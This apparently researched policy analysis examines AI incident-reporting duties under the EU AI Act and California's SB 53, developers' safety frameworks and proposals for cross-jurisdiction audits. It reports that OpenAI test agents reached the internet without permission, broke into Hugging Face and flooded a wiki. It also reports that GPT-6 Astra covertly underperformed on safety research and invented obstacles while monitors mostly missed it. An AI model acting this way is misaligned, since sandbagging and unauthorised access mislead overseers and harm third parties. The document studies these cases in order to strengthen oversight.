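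Even if the Act covers the models, the incident is reportable only if the harm is serious enough. Nobody died, and a site for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure like a power grid. Hugging Face also contained the attack, so any disruption was probably not irreversible. The compromised servers and stolen code might amount to serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't define how much harm counts as serious. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the incident much better, and OpenAI has signed the Code. The Code's reporting deadline would have been 25 July, five days after OpenAI discovered that its models were involved.

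Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right, since the case for reporting would be much weaker if every model involved were unreleased. The filing does not show that OpenAI accepted a legal duty to report. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company might report one even if its lawyers thought the Act did not apply.

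The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. They could test the limits of the law, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

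### Two episodes that outsiders found

In September, outside researchers revealed two more cases in which OpenAI's agents had used other people's websites. In one, agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed this episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

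In the other case, the researchers say agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode but had received no formal incident report.

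Press accounts of the wiki episode conflict. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it to the AI Office, citing its own article from earlier that month. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports, citing the Commission, that the company did file. Both could be right if OpenAI filed after Euractiv's earlier article.

Whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode affects how to interpret its silence about RubyGems. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, because it had reported only the most serious case. If OpenAI also reported the wiki episode, which seems to have done little damage, its reading was not so narrow, at least once the episode was public.

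### Attempts to change California's rule

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Newsom for the gap. He told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's stricter 2024 bill. That bill would have required developers to have safety protocols and cybersecurity protections in place before training a model, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

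The Hugging Face break-in fits SB 1047's definition better than SB 53's. But under SB 1047, California would still have had to decide whether the incident increased the risk of a much larger disaster.

The veto is only part of the explanation, because the legislature also narrowed the rule in a bill that Wiener wrote. In a 2025 press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener described SB 53 as requiring reports of major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments then added the condition that death or bodily injury must result. Without that condition, the third test would very probably have covered the break-in.

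OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it became the first major AI company to ask for changes to it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

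The proposal is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls *and* compromise its confidential information. Here is how that definition would apply to OpenAI's own cases:

| Episode | Would OpenAI's proposed definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes |
| Break-in to OpenAI's own systems | No, because no third party was affected |
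| Posts on the German wiki | Probably not, because posting on a wiki reveals nothing confidential |
| RubyGems | Only if the researchers are right about the security flaw, and the flaw could have exposed confidential data |

OpenAI would therefore have to report the incident it had already disclosed, but perhaps none of the others. The proposal would still improve on the current law, because it would not require anyone to be injured. The word "could" would also extend it to attempts that fail.

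No such amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026. OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislature's session ended on 31 August. In his September order, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on wider incident reporting, which suggests the legislature had not already widened it. The recommendations cannot change SB 53's definition by themselves, so legislators would have to act on them in the session that opens on 7 December.

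### A model that held back on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a different kind of incident, with no attack on outsiders, in which GPT-6 Astra covertly did poor safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI linked the behaviour to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks but did not find the exact cause.

Under SB 53, this case fails the first three tests because there was no stolen model, no catastrophe and no injury. The fourth test is again the difficult one. Inventing an obstacle is more straightforwardly deceptive than anything in the Hugging Face case, because the model misled the people it was working for. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed it. Staff noticed the behaviour in real work before OpenAI measured it with matched coding tasks, so the exception for evaluations would not cover all of it.

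It is less clear that Astra was trying to get around OpenAI's controls. A model might hide its lack of effort only to avoid a task it objected to. The link to catastrophic risk is also indirect. Completing about 10% of the graded items instead of 16% could slow work on safeguards for later models, but it would be hard to show that this materially increased the chance of 50 deaths. SB 53 probably did not require an incident report, though OpenAI would have had good reason to ask California for its view.

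The answer is clearer under the EU's definition. Astra had been on sale since September, so the exemption for unreleased models is less of an obstacle than it was in July. But poor work on research tasks would count as a serious incident only if it led to a death, a damaged power grid, a breach of fundamental rights or a cybersecurity breach, for instance because engineers relied on a safeguard that the model had deliberately built badly.

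Other duties may have applied. Signatories of the EU Code must update a model report when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the model's risks are acceptable. The November finding weakened OpenAI's earlier reassurance about Astra evading monitors, so the company may have had to send the AI Office a revised report. In California, the finding would also belong in the confidential summary of risks from internal use if OpenAI had assessed it as part of a catastrophic risk.

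Even under these duties, OpenAI would have had to report only to regulators. None of the regimes clearly required it to tell the public, so the November report is modest evidence in the company's favour, because it disclosed an embarrassing failure of OpenAI's monitoring that would have been very hard for outsiders to find.

### What silence can show

When a developer doesn't report an accident, the most likely reason may be that the law doesn't require it to. California's rules allowed OpenAI not to report the Hugging Face incident, and a developer with excellent safety practices could have made the same choice. The lack of a California report is therefore almost no evidence about a company's practices unless the incident clearly met one of the four tests.

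Late detection is more revealing. OpenAI wrote in its first announcement that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Five weeks later, it disclosed that an agent had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. But when the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the messages between agents or understand their significance. They had part of the system rebuilt, and OpenAI resumed the tests.

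OpenAI had described its July findings as preliminary, and the two accounts are compatible if "isolated" referred to how it had designed the environment. The change looks more like ignorance than concealment, because managers who understood the problem would have had little reason to restart the tests. Such ignorance is still a serious weakness. OpenAI took 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access to link its agents to an attack on another company, and by then Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion.

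The reporting deadlines do little to correct poor monitoring. They start when a developer discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors poorly gets more time than one that notices a problem at once, and a company that never notices has nothing to report. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring during training by law addresses this problem better than a shorter deadline would.

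Outsiders were also the first to publicise the wiki and RubyGems episodes. Three such cases in one summer are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, though they may share a cause, so they should not count as three independent failures. The Next Web reports that none of the monitoring in place detected the agents on the wiki. If so, OpenAI could not have reported that episode earlier.

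RubyGems looks more like a case of reluctance to report, because OpenAI had still filed no formal report a week after the researchers published their findings. But OpenAI disputes that its agents attempted anything harmful, and if it is right, there was no serious incident to report. The Code's category for cyberattacks might apply if the researchers are right, although a failed attempt may not count as a serious breach. To show reluctance, an investigator would need evidence that OpenAI's staff believed the episode was reportable and decided not to report it.

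The same uncertainty affects other companies. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, but only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted them to search their records, which would suggest that their detection had been weak. Or they may already have known about the incidents and waited until a competitor disclosed first.

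Internal records could distinguish between these explanations. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The FTC is using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can ask about an incident that fell below California's threshold or outside the AI Act. If it obtained messages from late May, for example, it could learn who at OpenAI knew that agents were reaching the internet and compare that with what the company was telling customers at the time. Its demands are not a finding that either company broke the law.

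## Do developers promise less when the promise is legally binding?

Critics suspect that AI companies keep their most demanding promises out of the documents that California can enforce. Comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal frameworks with their voluntary policies gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic's announcement of its legal framework mentioned no promise to pause, and OpenAI's legal framework has no equivalent of the disputed misalignment safeguards in its voluntary policy. But each legal framework also covers dangers that the company's voluntary policy leaves out. If the legal frameworks do make weaker promises on important points, SB 53, the California law that makes them enforceable, may be part of the reason.

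### Why a lawyer would delete the number

The argument has five steps:

1. A large developer must publish a safety framework, but it chooses what to promise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that the bill prescribes no particular standards.
2. The developer must then comply with its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't.
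3. A precise promise is easier to break, and a breach is easier to prove. If a developer writes that it will test every model for 200 hours, one timesheet can show a violation. If it writes that it will test models "appropriately", the state has to argue about what is appropriate.
4. Precision earns no legal credit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.
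5. A developer that wants to minimise its legal risk will therefore promise little, in vague terms.

The good-faith exception in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) strengthens the incentive to promise less, because it applies only to statements, not to a failure to follow the framework. A developer that honestly and reasonably underestimates a model's danger in a system card has a defence, but one that accidentally skips a test it promised does not.

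This makes it safer to report candidly than to promise, so one would expect developers to be frank in their model reports and promise little in their frameworks. OpenAI fits this pattern fairly well. It admitted the weaknesses in its monitoring in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, and less than four months later it published a legal framework in which it promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

### What the fine is worth

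Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of breaking a precise promise, the state has a 50% chance of penalising the breach, and the fine is the full $1 million. The average cost of making the promise is:

0.30 × 0.50 × $1,000,000 = $150,000

Gallagher reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $150,000 about every four minutes. The same amount is 0.03% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 treats as a large developer, with revenue just above $500 million. Vaguer wording would save less than that. If it reduced the chance of a breach to 5%, the developer would save $125,000.

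The probabilities are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. Even if Anthropic were certain to be fined the full amount, the fine would cost it less than half an hour of revenue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators originally proposed a maximum of $10 million, which would have raised the average cost to $1.5 million. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. If each of the nine ratings OpenAI may have owed for its three releases counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $9 million.

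Europe's fines are large enough to give developers a reason to promise less. At the same odds, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would have an expected cost to Anthropic of $90 million. But vague wording protects a developer less in Europe, because the EU Code requires measurable risk tiers, and a signatory that leaves out the numbers could be in breach.

### Costs beyond the fine

California's fine can't explain why developers promise so little in the frameworks the law requires. The reason has to be some other drawback that is greater for a binding promise than for a voluntary one.

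Reputational damage depends only partly on whether a promise is legally binding. The press reported xAI's breach of its limit on dishonesty even though no law required the company to keep it. An official finding would probably embarrass a company more than a critic's accusation, but the state would first have to make one. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a voluntary policy as well as a legally required one, though a state finding would strengthen their case.

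Lawsuits by people whom a model has harmed are a better candidate. Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalty, but the California Legislature left all other legal remedies in place. A victim could sue on other grounds and cite the broken promise as evidence of carelessness, which would probably carry more weight if the law had required the company to keep it. If a breach had even a 10% chance of adding $500 million to a company's losses in court, the average cost would be:

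0.30 × 0.10 × $500 million = $15 million

That is a hundred times the expected fine. These figures are again illustrative, but a company's lawyers could reasonably worry more about one large lawsuit than about enforcement by the Attorney General.

A precise promise also helps opponents gather evidence. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and with a 200-hour rule the opponent knows exactly which records to request. Precision also helps employees report violations. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they have reasonable cause to report a violation of the Act to the Attorney General. An engineer can recognise a test that stopped after 90 hours, but will find it much harder to show that testing wasn't "appropriate". Employees' reports matter because the Act has no routine check on compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation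 expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

The law lets a developer drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new framework with a justification, so the developer has less need to write vaguely. This weakens the argument that developers promise less when the promise is legally binding. However, deleting a promise attracts attention, and it doesn't help a company that has already broken it.

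### Evidence from financial disclosure

Accounting researchers have studied whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies say less. *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* (Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough, 2002) compared profit forecasts by managers in the United States with those by managers in Canada, where shareholders sued much less often. The Canadian managers issued more forecasts and made them more precise. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies provided less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures.

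Warnings about risk show the opposite pattern. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Nelson and Pritchard found that American companies at greater risk of lawsuits listed more risk factors, updated them more and described them more readably, especially while such warnings were voluntary. This is probably because a warning helps protect a company in court, whereas shareholders can sue over a forecast that turns out wrong.

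A safety framework is closer to a forecast, since the developer commits itself to future conduct. These studies therefore support the direction of the effect that the incentive argument predicts. They are weak evidence of its size under SB 53, because the companies studied faced shareholder lawsuits rather than a fine capped at $1 million. Thinner text is also not always worse, since the short audited climate passages discussed earlier tracked companies' actual exposure better than the longer reports did.

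### Pressure without a regulator

Strict promises can distort safety work even when nobody can enforce them. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, and led the 2026 rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how the company prepared for the old policy's upper thresholds, which staff generally understood to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as severely.

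Declaring that a model had crossed the line could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic and, in Karnofsky's view, of little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

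The evidence was often unclear enough for such pressure to matter. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the danger they guard against was small. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer in that position can comply with a precise rule on paper by deciding that its model falls just below the threshold. Someone comparing its documents would see a strict promise that had always been kept.

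Karnofsky also describes a promise that worked. The old policy called for strong defences against jailbreaks, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved them without something like that policy. The work required many departments to cooperate, and a public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to. He concludes that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews are a strong enough incentive.

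Karnofsky led the policy he is defending, and one commenter on his post pointed out that he has a financial interest in Anthropic. But his admission about pressure is more credible than the rest of his defence because it is uncomfortable for the company.

Gallagher's account also weakens the argument that developers promise little because their promises are legally binding. Anthropic retreated furthest in 2026, when it rewrote a policy that California could not enforce. The cost of keeping the promises is a better explanation. Gallagher recounts that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not accept lower returns.

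### Is a modest promise worth more?

GovAI describes three choices Anthropic faced. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind competitors. It could have kept the promise and then used the policy's escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the last because it considers honesty about constraints better than a commitment the company won't follow. But GovAI still thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

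Replies to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong are often harsher. One commenter argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Another says that Anthropic broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes and had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, so his expectations are a poor guide to what the company led others to believe.

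GovAI's argument is persuasive when the weaker promise can still be checked. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections is modest, but it was specific enough for outsiders to recognise the missing filters on its contractor platforms as an apparent breach. The argument is less persuasive for a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, because readers can rarely tell whether the company has kept it.

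### The case for open standards

Early rules may lock society into a bad arrangement, according to Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he warned that "regulation invites path dependency". This is a reason to leave standards open that is unrelated to protecting companies from lawsuits. Ball opposed California's SB 1047, partly because he thought its liability provisions were premature, but supports SB 53.

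Ball's example is AI that keeps learning after its release. Developers might do this by letting a model consider far more text at once, in which case the rules might not need to change much. Or the model might update its own weights as it works, which would create very different risks. A rule built around testing a finished model before release would suit the first design much better than the second. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, likewise argues that AI laws become outdated almost immediately. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* acknowledges that even a narrow law like SB 53 needs maintenance, since its value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

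*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, shares the concern about path dependency but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Because early choices tend to last, it recommends assessing risks early and basing disclosure on clear standards that policymakers develop. Some in the industry also wanted clarity. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes an analyst for Chamber of Progress, a trade group, who called the bill "a compliance minefield without clear standards".

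Ball is probably right that legislators shouldn't write particular tests into a statute. His argument is much weaker as a defence of vague company frameworks, because a developer can revise its own document whenever the technology changes. Uncertainty may excuse a loose threshold for abilities that no model has yet, but it doesn't excuse a missing rating for a model already on sale. Ball doesn't rely on companies' promises alone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they accept outside certification, which would give them a legal reason to meet a standard.

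### Telling legal caution from weak practice

A thin framework looks the same whether lawyers trimmed it or the company had little to put in it. Other evidence could help show which happened.

| Evidence | What legal caution would leave | What weak practice would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Internal rules | Staff follow stricter rules than the company publishes | Staff have no stricter rules |
| Drafts | Lawyers removed limits that the company was already meeting | Managers removed limits that it could not meet |
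| Missing promises | Precise ones of all kinds, including cheap ones | Mainly expensive ones, such as delays and tighter security |
| Framework sent to the EU | Precise thresholds | The same gaps as in public |
| Test and security records | Safeguards stayed the same after the binding text appeared | Staff skipped tests or loosened safeguards |

Outsiders can already look for one of these patterns by checking which kind of promise is missing. Anthropic included its security audits in the legal framework, even though a missed audit would be easy to prove. It announced no binding promise to pause, which could have cost it far more. This suggests that the company was avoiding expensive promises more than precise ones, but the evidence is only one pair of documents, and avoiding an expensive promise doesn't prove that the existing safeguards are weak.

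The internal rules and test records would be much better evidence. Drafts could be the most direct evidence, but American law often keeps lawyers' advice to their clients confidential, so an investigator might never see who removed a limit or why. The European framework would be informative because the possible fines are much larger. A company that gave the AI Office precise thresholds could hardly claim to fear binding numbers in general, though it might still fear how American plaintiffs would use them.

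Illinois will require independent compliance audits from January 2028, as MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. If a developer makes its framework vaguer as that date approaches, auditors could ask whether its staff still follow the old limits. If they do, lawyers probably changed the text out of legal caution, but that caution alone wouldn't explain the change if staff had stopped following the limits too.

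## What could an audit across jurisdictions achieve?

No regulator or auditor is required to read all of a developer's safety disclosures together. Several existing checks do part of this work. An auditor who could also see the developer's internal records could answer many of the questions its public documents leave open.

### Who checks developers' claims now?

| Check | Date | Must developers undergo it? | What outsiders examine |
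|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, external evaluation | Since August 2025 | Yes, if they signed the safety chapter, with two exceptions | The model |
| White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Only by their own pledge | The safety of models |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2028 | Yes, every year | Compliance with the Illinois Act |
| California, SB 813 | State criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | No | The risks of AI systems and models |
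| California, AB 1405 | Register of auditors due by 1 January 2029 | No, but auditors must register | Compliance with state law |
| New York, RAISE | No audit duty | No | Nothing compulsory |

The European rule on outside evaluation covers testing models, not checking paperwork. According to CSIS, signatories of the EU Code must use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one that already counts as safe enough or they cannot find suitable experts. The AI Act itself accepts purely internal evaluation, and companies complained that the Code went beyond it.

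New York and California both came close to requiring outside evaluation. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement, but legislators dropped it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. Developers in both states now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

Illinois kept its audit duty, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes how the audits will work. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, including whether it has followed its own safety framework,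 and assesses its internal controls. In the report, the auditor must judge whether the company has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

An Illinois auditor could catch a developer breaking a promise in its framework, but would have no duty to compare that framework with a European model report.

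California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". SB 813 expressly keeps audits voluntary, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It requires a state agency to determine which auditors have enough expertise and independence to become "independent verification organizations". From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from checking AI companies' compliance with state law, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*.

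Developers also accept some checks voluntarily. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its own policy. CSIS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluate their models before release.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, treats government checks on companies' claims as half of the law's design. That half is unfinished, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. The level of detail matters to auditors too, because they can do little with a framework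 that contains few specific promises.

Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without compulsory outside verification, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since said that his office is looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic and is examining the Hugging Face break-in (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). That is compatible with the group's warning, since the break-in was already a public scandal.

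### How much access does an auditor need?

The most detailed plan for such audits comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information", which could include training records, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff.

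Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At Level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At Level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, depends less on the company's own statements and examines the company as a whole. They recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at Level 4.

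Comparing disclosures across regimes would require roughly Level 2. An auditor who received only the documents the company chose to hand over might never see the one that conflicts with the others. Even at Level 2, a company determined to forge its test logs might go undetected.

### Auditing one model, step by step

GPT-6 Astra is a good example, because OpenAI and outside testers have published so much about it.

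The auditor would begin by collecting every version of the system card, the short safety overview and both of OpenAI's frameworks. OpenAI would also hand over its confidential disclosures: the full framework and model report it sent to the AI Office, its internal-risk summaries for California, and any incident reports. Illinois will also require regular internal-risk summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The auditor should get the original reports from AISI, Apollo Research and Irregular, because the system card contains only the parts that OpenAI selected.

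Old versions of developers' disclosures should still exist. CSIS found that developers generally have to keep compliance records for the life of a model plus five years in the American states, and for ten years in the EU. An auditor could probably obtain the earlier versions of Anthropic's legal framework that the company has removed from its website.

Next, the auditor would check that each pair of statements concerns the same company, model version, date, risk, threshold and safeguards. This should remove many apparent conflicts. OpenAI would have to explain in writing any that remained. Separate interviews with the staff who ran a test and those who wrote about it would help, since an answer the two groups had agreed on could hide a misunderstanding between them.

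For Astra, the auditor's list of questions might begin like this:

| What the public can see | Question for OpenAI | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The system card has no loss-of-control tier | Did OpenAI assign one, and did it tell the AI Office? | EU model report; minutes of the Safety Advisory Group |
| The card gives a 12.0% rate of supply-chain attacks and a press report gives 29.2% | Do the figures come from the same scenarios and model version? | AISI's test logs and its messages to OpenAI |
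| OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra until it met new safeguards | How much work, and did the summary for California cover it? | Internal tickets; the summary itself |
| The safety overview leaves out caveats that are in the card | Who left them out, and why? | Drafts and comments |

The auditor would then check a sample of claims against test logs, decision records and incident tickets. Suppose the documents contain 300 factual claims, 15 of which are false, and the auditor checks 60 at random. The auditor misses every false claim only if all 15 are among the 240 unchecked ones:

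240/300 × 239/299 × … × 226/286 ≈ 0.03

The chance of finding at least one false claim is therefore about 97%. If only one claim is false, the chance falls to 60 in 300, or 20%. A random sample will probably reveal generally careless reporting but miss a single lie. The auditor should therefore check every claim that mattered to the decision to release the model, and sample the rest.

Financial auditors also work in the opposite direction, starting from a company's records and checking whether each transaction reached the accounts. An AI auditor who did the same could find problems that are missing from every disclosure. For instance, a complete list of the places where Anthropic's models ran would have included the contractor platforms that the company overlooked in its February risk report. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to examine whole organisations, because testing only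 one component can lead to wrong conclusions about the rest.

The findings would need an expiry date. OpenAI revised the Astra card twice within a month of the release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days. They suggest that auditors specify the conditions under which each finding holds and that a new release or a serious incident trigger another review.

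### What would only this audit reveal?

Some open questions about developers require internal records to answer, but don't require comparing disclosures across regimes. For example, an auditor could tell from test logs alone whether Google finished evaluating the upgraded Deep Think before releasing it.

Other problems would be found only if someone could compare confidential filings to different regulators. Suppose a developer told the AI Office that its model could reliably evade monitoring, but left this out of its internal-risk summary for California. Neither regulator would have any reason to suspect that the filings differed, and the public would see neither document.

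A developer might also describe the same incident differently to different regulators. It could tell California that a model's deception had not materially increased catastrophic risk, and so did not have to be reported, while telling the AI Office that it had undermined the developer's case for the model's safety. Both statements might be defensible under each regime's legal definitions. But the auditor could ask for the analysis behind them, and it would be a bad sign if the company had written two analyses that stated different facts.

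An audit could also clear a company. If the auditor confirmed that OpenAI had given the AI Office a loss-of-control tier for Astra, the remaining complaint would be that OpenAI had not told the public.

### Getting around the secrecy rules

Regulators cannot freely pool their files. Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must protect the trade secrets and other confidential information it receives. It may exchange this information with regulators outside the EU only under a confidentiality arrangement that provides adequate protection, and there appears to be none with California.

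SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public records requests. California may share incident reports with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The Act does not mention foreign regulators, and it does not give similar permission to share internal-risk summaries.

An auditor could avoid most of these obstacles by getting the documents from the developer. The confidentiality duties bind the regulators, and a company is usually free to show its own reports to someone it trusts, as it does with financial auditors and security testers. The auditor could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. The auditor would also need good security, because its files would describe, in one place, a developer's most dangerous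 models and the weaknesses in their safeguards.

The company could, however, give the auditor a different version from the one it filed. To prevent this without revealing any contents, regulators could compute a *hash* of each filing, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the file, and confirm with the company's consent that the auditor's copy produces the same code.

Publishing the results could also be difficult, because a company might object that almost any criticism reveals a secret. Anthropic (2026) suggests a reasonable rule in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for legislation. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report. They could not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, but could generally publish anything else, including their opinion of the redactions and of the company's treatment of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues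 would give the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and let the public see a summary or redacted version.

Agreements between regulators would still help, because a voluntary audit depends on the company's cooperation. The Commission and California could sign a narrow one, perhaps limited to incidents that affect both places, and the American states could use the existing channel for financial regulators, as Narayan proposed. In Europe, a panel of 60 independent scientific experts, in place since June 2026, could help identify cases. An alert from the panel allows the Commission to investigate a risky model, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). One third of the members can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer.

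### One report with local annexes

Developers could prevent many mismatches by writing one core report about each model and adding a short annex for each regime:

| Part | What it would contain | Who would read it |
|---|---|---|
| Core report | Model version, tests and their conditions, results, safeguards, outside evaluations | All regulators; the public, with redactions |
| California annex | Catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it; risks from internal use | Public, except the part on internal use |
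| EU annex | Manipulation and other systemic risks; the case that the remaining risk is acceptable | AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| New York and Illinois annexes | Anything those states require beyond California's rules | Public or state agencies, as each law provides |
| Reconciliation | An explanation of every difference in tiers, thresholds and dates | Everyone who receives the core report |

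The last part would reconcile risk tiers the way Daimler-Benz's table reconciled its German and American profits. For example, OpenAI would have to explain how Tiers 2 and 3 in its legal framework relate to High and Critical in its voluntary policy.

The American annexes could be short. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in February that New York had aligned its law with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork. SB 813 already requires California's agency to accept, as far as practicable, audits and reports that companies prepared for similar rules, if they meet its requirements.

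The EU is harder to include because its model report is longer and mostly confidential. Its legal definitions also differ, but this matters less for the core report, which would describe what the developer did and found. The annexes could cover whether a result amounts to a catastrophic or systemic risk.

When disclosures share a core report, agreement between the copied passages is no evidence of sound practice. The auditor would therefore have to spend less time comparing the disclosures with each other and more time comparing the core report with the records.

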